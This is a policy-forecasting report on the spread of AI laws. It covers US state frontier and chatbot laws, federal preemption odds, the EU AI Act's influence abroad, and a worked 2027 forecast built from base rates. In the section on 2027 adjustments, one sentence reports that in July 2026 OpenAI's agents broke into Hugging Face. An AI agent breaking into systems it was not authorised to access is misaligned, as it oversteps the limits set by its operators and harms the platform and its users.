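The threat of preemption can discourage a legislature from passing a law or hurry it into passing one, depending largely on whether existing laws would survive. Suppose a legislature sees a 40% chance that Congress will preempt AI laws next year. If preemption would void existing laws too, a bill passed now has a 60% chance of surviving, and members may prefer to spend the session on something else. If preemption would spare existing laws, members have a reason to pass the bill now, before Congress can block it. North Carolina's cities rushed to pass smoking rules when they faced preemption that would spare existing ones.

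The FRONTIER Act's July text would have barred "new substantive obligations". According to the official summary, this clause was aimed at laws already on the books, so states had little reason to race, even though the wording sounds like the second case. A threat can still hurry state lawmakers, who may want to influence the federal text or give Congress more state laws to worry about overriding.

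The 2026 sessions don't show a strong effect in either direction. Levy, citing the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills than in 2025. The number of laws passed by 1 July fell slightly, but fewer legislatures met. The sponsor of Illinois's frontier bill openly dismissed the president's threat.

Comparing laws on different subjects is more informative, because the president's threat exempted child safety. In 2026, ten more states adopted companion chatbot laws, while only one more adopted a frontier developer law. A threat that slowed only the laws it targeted would produce this difference, but the chatbot lawsuits and the small number of frontier bills could also explain it.

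The clearest cases of presidential pressure, Utah's stalled frontier bill and Florida's blocked chatbot rules, are in Republican states, which suggests that such pressure works mainly on a president's own party. Democratic Colorado also gave up its law while facing lawsuits, but its governor had wanted changes from the start. A forecaster might therefore lower the 2026 hazard for frontier laws in Republican states and leave it unchanged in Democratic ones. Because Democrats are about to control Congress, the same adjustment for 2027 should rest much more on the president's opposition than on the chance of a preemptive statute.

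### The odds in Congress

AI bills in Congress succeed less often than bills overall. Le and colleagues give a base rate of 2.5% for AI bills, compared with just under 4% for all bills in Nay's data. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing the Brennan Center's tracker, says members introduced over 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress and none became law.

Committee approval has not been enough either. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional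 leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

These counts, like Yano and colleagues', miss provisions that pass inside larger bills. The annual defence act passed in December 2025 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, and the Great American AI Act incorporated text from several smaller bills. The nine health policies likewise became national through two acts.

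Current bills that haven't become law will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A question about whether a particular numbered bill will pass will therefore almost certainly resolve "no". A more useful question is whether any federal frontier developer law will pass by the end of 2028.

Counting whole Congresses gives a better estimate than multiplying the 2.5% by the number of proposals, because the three proposals are rivals on one subject and Congress would probably merge them or choose between them. Since 2005, eleven Congresses have ended, or are about to end, without passing a general breach notification law. Four have done so without passing a comprehensive privacy law since California passed its own in 2018. With no successes in these 15 attempts, the formula (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of successes and *n*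 the number of attempts, gives about a 6% chance of success in the next Congress.

There are good reasons for a higher estimate. Most of the sponsors will be in the majority from January, and Yano and colleagues found that this greatly improved a bill's chances. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models, so a veto is less certain than it would have been a year ago. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard, though without ending the patchwork of state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party.

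If these conditions multiply the odds by five, the chance rises from 6% to about 24%. The factor of five is a judgement. Someone who thinks the past year's AI incidents have changed Congress more deeply could reasonably use ten, which gives 38%.

Congress could pass a federal law without preempting state laws. All three current proposals would let stronger state laws stand, but a compromise with Senate Republicans or the White House could bring back a limit on how strict state laws can be. If a federal law has a 24% chance of passing, a forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance that it would include such a limit gets an 8% chance that Congress will displace the state frontier laws by the end of 2028. The chance is lower for chatbot laws that protect children, which the White House and the July FRONTIER Act both left to the states.

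## AI laws across countries: does the European model spread as its privacy law did

In 2024 the European Union enacted the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that the Act's supporters presented it as the likely global standard. Their precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia have used as a template. By December 2026 only a few countries had passed AI laws that resemble the EU's, and the EU had postponed the Act's main requirements.

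### Fifty years of privacy laws

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

Other lists are shorter. IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* counted 120 countries in 2017 and 137 in 2024, or about 2.4 new ones a year. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* reports that an updated IAPP directory has 144. As with AI bills, a forecast of the total has to specify which list it will be checked against.

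No agreed figure exists for how many of these laws follow European rules, partly because a law can follow them to any degree. Counting only each country's first law also misses much of the copying. Albania passed its first data protection law in 2008 and replaced it in December 2024 with one that explicitly aligns with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that maps such laws. The new law did not add to the number of adopters, although it copied the EU more closely than the old one. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* counts 12 countries that passed their first law in 2023 and 2024, and concludes that revisions now matter more than first laws.

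CEPA says the copying happens because many governments share Europe's concerns and want data to keep flowing from Europe. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which finds that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra safeguards. Fewer than 20 countries and territories have such a decision, so the decisions themselves can't explain most of the 172 laws, though the hope of getting one may explain some. Albania has a further reason, since it wants to join the EU and must bring its laws into line first. Other governments may simply have wanted a respectable text to start from, and the adoption counts don't show how much each motive mattered.

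### What the Brussels effect means

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way market forces carry EU rules abroad. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term more broadly and distinguishes two forms. In a de facto effect, companies choose to follow EU rules in countries that don't require them. In a de jure effect, other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

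Neither form includes EU laws that bind foreign companies directly. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial reach as a separate effect. An American company that obeys the GDPR when it handles Europeans' data is complying with a law that applies to it, so its compliance is little evidence that the rules are spreading.

Only the de jure effect directly adds to the number of countries with a law, but a de facto effect could raise or lower that number. If companies already follow EU rules everywhere, other governments get much of the benefit without legislating, as may have happened with California's law on connected devices. But the companies may lobby for the same rules at home so that local rivals face the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found this second route common for American and Californian rules, but they knew of only one EU example, an environmental management scheme.

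### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Its main requirements covered "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Before selling one, a company would have had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the law's standards for areas such as data, record-keeping and human oversight.

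They expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products, including medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and unlikely for the bans. They based the forecast on five conditions.

| Condition | Judgement in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large market that multinational companies serve | Favourable | Still favourable |
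| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Likely | True of most enacted laws, though some US proposals go further |
| Capacity to write and enforce good rules | High | In doubt after missed deadlines |
| Demand that holds up despite higher costs | Fairly likely for some products | Untested for high-risk systems |
| High cost of making a separate version for the EU | True of some products | Disputed |

The forecast for high-risk products remains untested because those rules don't yet apply. Researchers disagree most about how much it would cost companies to offer separate versions for Europe and elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. One argument is that separate versions are cheaper for AI than they were under the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store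 data and record consent, and running a weaker set elsewhere made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, calls for safety measures in the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost far more than customising its paperwork.

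Both arguments could be right, but about different products. If so, the de facto effect will be strongest for the most capable general-purpose models and weaker for ordinary high-risk software. That would nearly reverse the emphasis of the 2022 forecast, which focused on high-risk products and treated general-purpose models as a possible addition.

Siegmann and Anderljung described four routes to a de jure effect: voluntary copying, international bodies, lobbying by companies that already comply, and conditions the EU attaches to trade. They thought voluntary copying was most plausible in countries that are smaller than the United States or China, need compatibility with EU rules, and have no large AI companies to object. They considered trade conditions implausible because the AI Act had nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions.

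Probably the most important difference between the two laws is that a country that copies the GDPR may gain easier access to European data, while copying the AI Act brings no similar reward. Its companies would still have to meet the EU's own rules to sell in the EU, whatever their national law requires.

International bodies have had limited reach so far. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including five from Latin America but none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

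Siegmann and Anderljung thought individual US states were much more likely than the federal government to copy the EU. Colorado did borrow the EU's risk-based approach for its 2024 law. The two also doubted that the US would legislate more strictly than the EU. Congress has not done so, but the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would go further than the AI Act.

More cautious forecasts seem more accurate so far. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted a limited Brussels effect. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expected the Act to be influential, but perhaps less so than the GDPR, because it relies on EU institutions and reflects political compromises specific to the EU. None of these forecasts specified how many countries would adopt similar laws or by when.

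It is also early to call the AI Act a failure by the GDPR's standard. The Act is about two years and five months old. When the GDPR was that age, in October 2018, Brazil had passed its well-known GDPR-style law only two months earlier. But the GDPR had a head start that the AI Act lacked, because it replaced a 1995 EU directive that other countries had been copying for two decades.

### The EU postpones its own rules

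The AI Act depends on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps current, says the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

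The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported final approval by member governments later that month. The rules now apply as follows:

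- Since February 2025: the original bans.
- Since August 2025: duties on developers of general-purpose models.
- Since 2 December 2026: new bans, which the Parliament's press release associates with apps that make fake nude images.
- From December 2027, instead of August 2026: rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement.
- From August 2028, instead of August 2027: rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

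The Parliament says the amendments keep the Act's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little has changed but sees that as the problem, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only delayed dealing with this. If she is right, the amended Act is not much easier for other countries to copy than the original.

Little direct evidence shows how the delay affected countries that imitated the EU's law. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, almost a year after South Korea had passed its law. Vietnam passed an AI law with risk tiers three weeks after the proposal, so the proposed delay did not stop every follower. Brazil's lower house postponed its vote in the summer of 2026, just as the EU was approving the amendments, but press reports point to domestic causes.

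Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, other governments have no results from them to study when judging whether such rules work. Lawmakers who looked to Colorado faced the same problem. South Korea's law, which imitates the EU's, took effect nearly two years before the EU's high-risk rules will, so the first evidence may come from South Korea.

### What other countries kept and dropped

The table covers four enacted national laws and two bills that drew comparisons with the EU's.

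| Country | Status | Similar to the EU's Act | Left out or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Duties on "high-impact" AI, labels on AI-generated content, safety duties for the most capable models | No bans, fewer conformity assessments, milder penalties |
| Japan | Passed May 2025, fully in force September 2025 | Very little | No risk tiers, bans or fines |
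| Kazakhstan | Signed November 2025, in force January 2026 | Risk levels, some bans, labels | No separate regime for general-purpose models |
| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Risk levels, conformity assessment for high-risk systems, labels | Three risk levels, with much of the detail left to government decrees |
| Brazil | Passed the Senate December 2024, pending in the lower house | Risk levels, bans, impact assessments | Adds payment to copyright holders |
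| Canada | Introduced June 2022, died January 2025 | Duties on "high-impact" systems | Left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations |

South Korea's AI law is the clearest example of a softer version of the EU's AI Act. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following the EU's Act and then Colorado's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* calls its enforcement comparatively moderate. *AI regulation in South Korea*, a guide by the consultancy Nemko Digital, says the law contains no bans.

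South Korea's government then softened the law further. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, says the science ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the ministry's documents compare the intended effect to a moratorium. A forecaster who had predicted only that South Korea would adopt an EU-style law would have been right, but would have missed this delay in enforcement.

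Brazil's bill has stalled for reasons that have little to do with the EU. In June 2026 the president of the lower house delayed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. By then the bill had picked up 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) indicates that the bill was still in the lower house in early November.

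CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's and seventeen more bills, though analysts doubt it can enforce them. The first law dates from 2023, so the EU's Act, like Washington State's privacy bill, had an imitator while it was still a proposal.

These five cases loosely support the idea that countries without large AI companies are the most likely to copy the EU voluntarily. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Peru stayed fairly close to the EU's structure, while South Korea weakened it and Japan mostly ignored it. But Japan and South Korea also differ from the other three in wealth and institutions, and with so few cases, many other explanations would fit equally well.

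Some parts of the EU text have spread more widely than others. Three of the four enacted laws in the table place extra duties on riskier systems, but only Kazakhstan's and Vietnam's include bans. The formula used earlier for privacy provisions gives a 67% chance that the next national AI law will have such duties and a 50% chance that it will have bans, though four laws are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

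### A definition that spread by itself

In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system. The definition centres on a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The AI Act uses the same phrase, and Colorado's 2024 law, California's SB 53 and the Council of Europe treaty use close versions.

Matching definitions make it easy to overestimate the EU's influence. Someone who used software to compare Colorado's law with the AI Act would find them and might conclude that Colorado had copied the EU, when both could have copied the OECD. A forecaster can expect the next AI law to use similar wording even if its drafters reject everything else in the European model.

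Countries that share definitions and principles for AI still impose different duties. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compared eleven sets of AI rules with the OECD's AI principles. It found that governments imposed different requirements to put the same principle into practice, drawing on ten policy areas, from consumer protection to content moderation.

### Many strategies, few binding laws

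National AI strategies have spread much further than AI laws. A strategy sets out what a government hopes to do about AI and is usually not binding. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries for strategies. Canada published the first in 2017. The number of countries with a strategy reached 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 by mid-2025, which is consistent with that total.

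These figures don't follow an S-curve, because the hazard (the chance that a country without a strategy adopts one in a given year) barely changed. It averaged 6.6% a year from 2017 to 2020, 6.3% in 2021 and 2022, and 7.1% from 2023 to 2025. Countries acting independently at a steady rate would produce the same pattern. The totals may be based on different definitions of a strategy, so small differences between the periods mean little, but they show no sign of the acceleration that contagion would cause.

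Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies for their goals, methods and principles. Support for research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but only 23 include human rights as a goal. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation, so publishing a strategy is weak evidence that a binding law will follow. They excluded strategies that were not publicly available in English. The coding shows which themes the strategies share, but not who influenced whom.

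They also compared national strategies with three regional ones. African Union members' strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. EU members agreed with the Commission on economic goals and regulation but put less emphasis on diversity and inclusion.

Schwab and colleagues studied individual provisions. They mapped rules that affect general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. The data run to 30 July 2026 and cover four subjects:

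- assessment of severe risks
- independent evaluation of models
- prohibitions
- reporting of serious incidents

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU made evaluation a binding duty for model developers. A forecaster who counts AI policies will therefore see rapid spread, even though enforceable duties on developers have spread very little.

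*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which voluntary guidelines and strategies dominated AI governance until a turning point at the end of 2022. Few general AI laws have followed, so this sequence may not mean that today's guidance will become law. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) still describes South Korea as one of the few countries with comprehensive legislation.

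No published study seems to have applied event history analysis to binding AI laws across countries, as researchers have done for US states. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy has a project on how AI policies spread between countries and why some governments make firmer commitments than others. Until such work produces estimates, it is hard to tell whether countries with similar laws copied one another or responded independently to similar conditions, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of public lists of the AI systems that governments use, warns that similar designs may come from similar administrative problems or a limited shared vocabulary.

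### Forecasting countries instead of states

There are far fewer cases to study among countries than among US states. In the 29 months since the AI Act's publication, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have passed laws with EU-style duties for riskier systems, a rate of about 1.25 laws a year. With roughly 165 countries outside the EU, the annual hazard is less than 1%. The hazard for companion chatbot laws among US states in 2026 was 21%.

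A forecaster using the rate of 1.25 a year would expect two or three more such laws by the end of 2028. If laws pass independently of one another at that rate, there is an 8% chance of none and a 96% chance of five or fewer. But three cases are too few to estimate the rate well, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance of none to about 12% and lowers the chance of five or fewer to about 87%. Any laws missing from the list would raise the forecast, as would the bills that Schwab and colleagues mention as under way in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile.

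Outside pressure also matters more between countries than between US states. No state can offer another market access as the EU can through an adequacy decision, and no state faces a trade dispute over its chatbot law. Outside pressure can also discourage regulation. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that rules on foreign technology companies once spread because few people paid attention to them, and that the US now treats control over its own AI development as a strategic matter. A forecaster should therefore track trade talks with Washington as well as with Brussels.

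Outside the US, a bill's introduction can be a much stronger sign that it will pass. About one in ten US state AI bills becomes law, partly because any member can introduce one. In a parliamentary system, the cabinet usually controls a majority and its bills usually pass. Japan's cabinet submitted its AI bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it three months later. In such countries, it is harder to forecast whether the cabinet will propose a law at all, which depends more on ministries and coalition agreements than on committee chairs.

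Government bills can fail. Canada's AI bill died after two and a half years when the prime minister, whose party lacked a majority, had Parliament's session ended. The rule about cabinet bills also doesn't apply to presidential systems. South Korea's assembly passed its AI law with 260 of 264 votes, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, but Brazil's bill came from a senator and has spent two years in the lower house. The best way to forecast Brazil's bill is the same as for a bill in an American legislature, which is to look at who controls the agenda, whether the two chambers agree on a text, and how much of the session is left.

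## A worked forecast for the 2027 state sessions

The forecast below is this report's own and uses information up to 7 December 2026. It estimates how many more states will enact a frontier developer law by the end of 2027 and what a typical new law will contain. Several inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### The question

How many states other than California, New York and Illinois will enact a frontier developer law by 31 December 2027? The following rules settle the count:

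- The law must make developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish a safety framework or report serious incidents. Connecticut's whistleblower protections are not enough.
- The date that matters is enactment, whether by signature, by veto override or without the governor's signature.
- New laws in the three existing states don't count.
- A law still counts if Congress or a court later displaces it.

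The signing date should come from the state's official record, because secondary sources can disagree. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* gives 16 December 2025 as the date New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, while IAPP's *The new frontier* gives 19 December. A three-day difference could change the forecast's outcome for a bill signed around New Year.

### A base rate from three precedents

Three states have a frontier law, so the most useful precedents are laws that also reached three states. The table covers each precedent for the four years after the year of its third adoption.

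| Precedent | Years | Adoptions | State-years | Yearly hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive privacy | 2022–2025 | 16 | 161 | 9.9% |
| Cybersecurity safe harbour | 2022–2025 | 4 | 182 | 2.2% |
| Biometric privacy | 2018–2021 | 0 | 188 | 0% |

The average hazard is 4%. Frontier laws have spread at a similar rate, with two adoptions in about 57 state-years since California's, or 3.5%. Breach notification laws have no comparable period because they spread from one state to 22 in a single year. A later step allows for a burst like that.

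At 4% each, the 47 remaining states would produce 1.9 new laws in 2027.

### Party control, earlier bills and recent incidents

Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states that have passed frontier laws. *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats* (Nichanian, 2026) reports that the November elections gave them the same control in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They also won veto-proof majorities in Vermont, which has a Republican governor. *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor* (Pantazi, 2026) counted 16 states under full Democratic control before the election and projected 22 after it. Including Vermont, Democrats can now pass a frontier law without Republican support in 20 of the 47 states that lack one, up from 13 before the election.

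The forecast assumes that a state under Democratic control is five times as likely to adopt as any other state. The factor could be higher, since only Democratic-controlled states have adopted so far, but Illinois's bill also had Republican votes. Keeping the 4% average for the old political map gives hazards of 9.5% for Democratic states and 1.9% for the rest. On the new map, those hazards give a forecast of 2.4 laws instead of 1.9.

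A frontier bill from 2026 is a sign that someone in the state is willing to sponsor one. IAPP and the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* between them list 2026 frontier bills in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. The forecast sets the probability of adoption in these states at three times that of other states under similar party control, and lowers the other states' probabilities so that the average for each party-control group stays the same.

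Coming close to passing does not justify a further increase in the forecast for any of the seven bills. Utah's HB 286 reached a House committee report, but on 6 March the House filed it with the bills that had not passed (BillTrack50, 2026). KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes the failure to White House opposition, which could easily continue in 2027. A Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text, but the state's legislature sends unusually few bills to the floor. Sponsors in nearly every state also have to start again, because only New Jersey and Virginia let bills carry over from 2026 to 2027, according to MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*.

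The last adjustment multiplies every hazard by 1.5 to account for the AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so 2027 is their first chance to respond. A larger factor would be reasonable if California's AI law had exposed the incidents, as its breach notification law helped expose the ChoicePoint data breach. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that companies voluntarily disclosed much of what is known, and that it is unclear whether the attack met the state's reporting threshold.

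With rounding, the 47 states fall into four groups.

| Group | States | Chance for each | Expected laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic control, frontier bill in 2026 | Massachusetts, Michigan, Vermont, Virginia | 30% | 1.20 |
| Democratic control, no listed bill | Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Washington, Wisconsin | 10% | 1.60 |
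| Other control, frontier bill in 2026 | Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah | 7% | 0.21 |
| Other control, no listed bill | Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, New Hampshire, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota, Texas, West Virginia, Wyoming | 2% | 0.48 |
| Total | 47 | | 3.49 |

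Each of the four states in the first row is more likely to pass a law than any of the 16 in the second row, but those 16 should pass more laws in total.

### Prefiled bills and sponsors

California's legislators introduced several bills on frontier AI when their new session opened on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would add safety requirements, state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers, and emergency orders. A Senate package would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general is also backing a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development.

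None of these bills can add to the count, because California already has a frontier law. They could still influence other states, since the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsoring AB 1 and could promote its text elsewhere.

It is too early to adjust the other states' forecasts for prefiled bills. Texas, for example, opened filing on 9 November and closes it on 12 March, according to Texas Policy Research's *Legislative Calendar*. Once bills appear, a forecaster should check who sponsors them. In the states where party control changed, a member who was in the minority last year may now chair the committee that hears the bill. A frontier bill from a committee chair or a majority leader would justify doubling that state's odds, which raises a 10% chance to 18%.

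### The preemption branch

The estimated chance that Congress would pass a law displacing state frontier laws by the end of 2028 was 8%. Assigning half of that to 2027 gives 4%.

Congress could still preempt state AI laws under Democratic control. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have overridden those laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But any such law would be hard to pass. ABC News' *Democrats flip statehouses in midterm wave* (2026) showed Democrats with 54 Senate seats and two races undecided, short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that a bill must also survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

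If Congress passes a preemptive law in 2027, it will probably do so after many state sessions have ended, so the forecast halves the state hazards in this branch instead of setting them to zero. Including this branch lowers the expected number of new laws only from 3.5 to 3.4, because preemption is unlikely and would come late.

### From state chances to a range

If the 47 states act independently, the chance of no new law is the product of each state's chance of not adopting:

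0.7⁴ × 0.9¹⁶ × 0.93³ × 0.98²⁴ = 2.2%

A spreadsheet can find the chance of every other total by adding one state at a time. If *P*(*n*) is the chance of *n* laws among the states added so far, a new state with hazard *h* changes it to:

(1 − *h*) × *P*(*n*) + *h* × *P*(*n* − 1)

But shared shocks make states move together, so the second version allows for three kinds of year:

- A quiet year (45%), in which every hazard is half the figure in the table.
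- An ordinary year (40%), with the hazards as shown.
- A burst (15%), with every hazard 2.5 times as high. The expected total is then 8.7 laws, or 19% of the remaining states, close to the 21% that adopted a companion chatbot law in 2026.

These weights leave the average hazard unchanged, so any difference from the first version comes from states moving together.

| New adopters by the end of 2027 | Independent states | Three kinds of year | The same, with preemption |
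| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| At least 3 | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| At least 5 | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| At least 7 | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

Dropping the independence assumption widens the 90% range from 1 to 6 new adopters to 0 to 10, and raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 2.9. The chance of ten or more new laws rises from about one in a thousand to a more realistic one in twenty. The chance of five or more barely changes, so a forecaster who tested the two versions only on that question would miss the difference.

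### The contrast with companion chatbots

Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws, enough to use the spread of these laws as the base rate. In 2026, 21% of the states without such a law passed one. The forecast rounds this to a 20% chance for each of the other 38 states in 2027.

The most willing states may already have acted, which is a reason to lower the forecast. But the four legislatures that had no regular session in 2026 will meet in 2027, and several other states had bills that advanced without becoming law, which are reasons to raise it. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Virginia's Senate passed a chatbot bill and committees in Utah and Arizona approved bills, but none of those three states is among the twelve. The forecast doesn't adjust for party control because both Republican and Democratic states have passed these laws. It also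 has no separate scenario for federal preemption, since federal proposals have mostly exempted child safety.

The expected number of new chatbot laws is 7.6, about twice the number for frontier laws. That would bring the total number of states with chatbot laws to about 20. The 90% range is 4 to 12 if the states are independent and 2 to 20 with the same three kinds of year. If the two subjects can have different kinds of year, there is still a fair chance that more states will adopt frontier laws than chatbot laws. For example, a major AI security incident could lead many states to pass frontier laws while interest in chatbots fades.

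### What a new frontier law would say

The probabilities below apply to a typical new frontier law, if a state passes one. Each again starts from (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 80% for a provision in all three existing laws and 20% for one in none of them.

| Provision | Probability | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 80% | All three laws share nearly the same definitions |
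| Reserves the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | 70% | The existing threshold, but AB 1 would use $100 million in yearly research spending |
| Published safety framework | 95% | In all three laws, and close to the definition of a frontier law |
| Reports of serious incidents | 93% | The same |
| Deadline of 72 hours or less for most incident reports | 65% | New York allows 72 hours, and AB 1 would allow 24 |
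| Fines that can reach $1 million or more | 80% | New York's run into the millions for repeat violations |
| Yearly outside audits | 40% | Illinois only |
| Child safety duties in the same law | 25% | In none of the three, but in several recent bills |
| Private lawsuits | 8% | In none of the three, and rare in enacted privacy laws |

JD Supra's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026) is the source for New York's deadline and fines. The probability for private lawsuits is below the formula's 20% because privacy laws have a longer record on the same dispute.

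The probabilities also depend on which state acts. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) found that bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined catastrophic risks with harm to children. Illinois later enacted a frontier law that did not combine the two. Republicans hold more power in the other three states, and child safety provisions may make a frontier bill acceptable to them and to the White House. If one of those three states adopts a frontier law, 60% is a better estimate than 25% for the chance that it includes child safety duties.

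AB 1 is the main reason not to rely too heavily on the existing template. It would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, and to report incidents within one hour when lives are at imminent risk. But California's governor probably can't sign it until autumn. States whose sessions end by June will have only a bill to copy, not an enacted law, as the states that followed Washington's privacy bill did at first.

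### How far the answer moves

Each row below changes one input of the main forecast and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Expected new frontier laws |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 |
| Comprehensive privacy as the only precedent | 8.5 |
| Safe harbours as the only precedent | 1.9 |
| Biometric privacy as the only precedent, with a hazard of 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Party control as it was before the November elections | 2.7 |
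| No increase for the incidents of 2026 | 2.3 |
| No chance of preemption | 3.5 |
| A 25% chance of preemption | 3.1 |
| Preemption certain | 1.7 |

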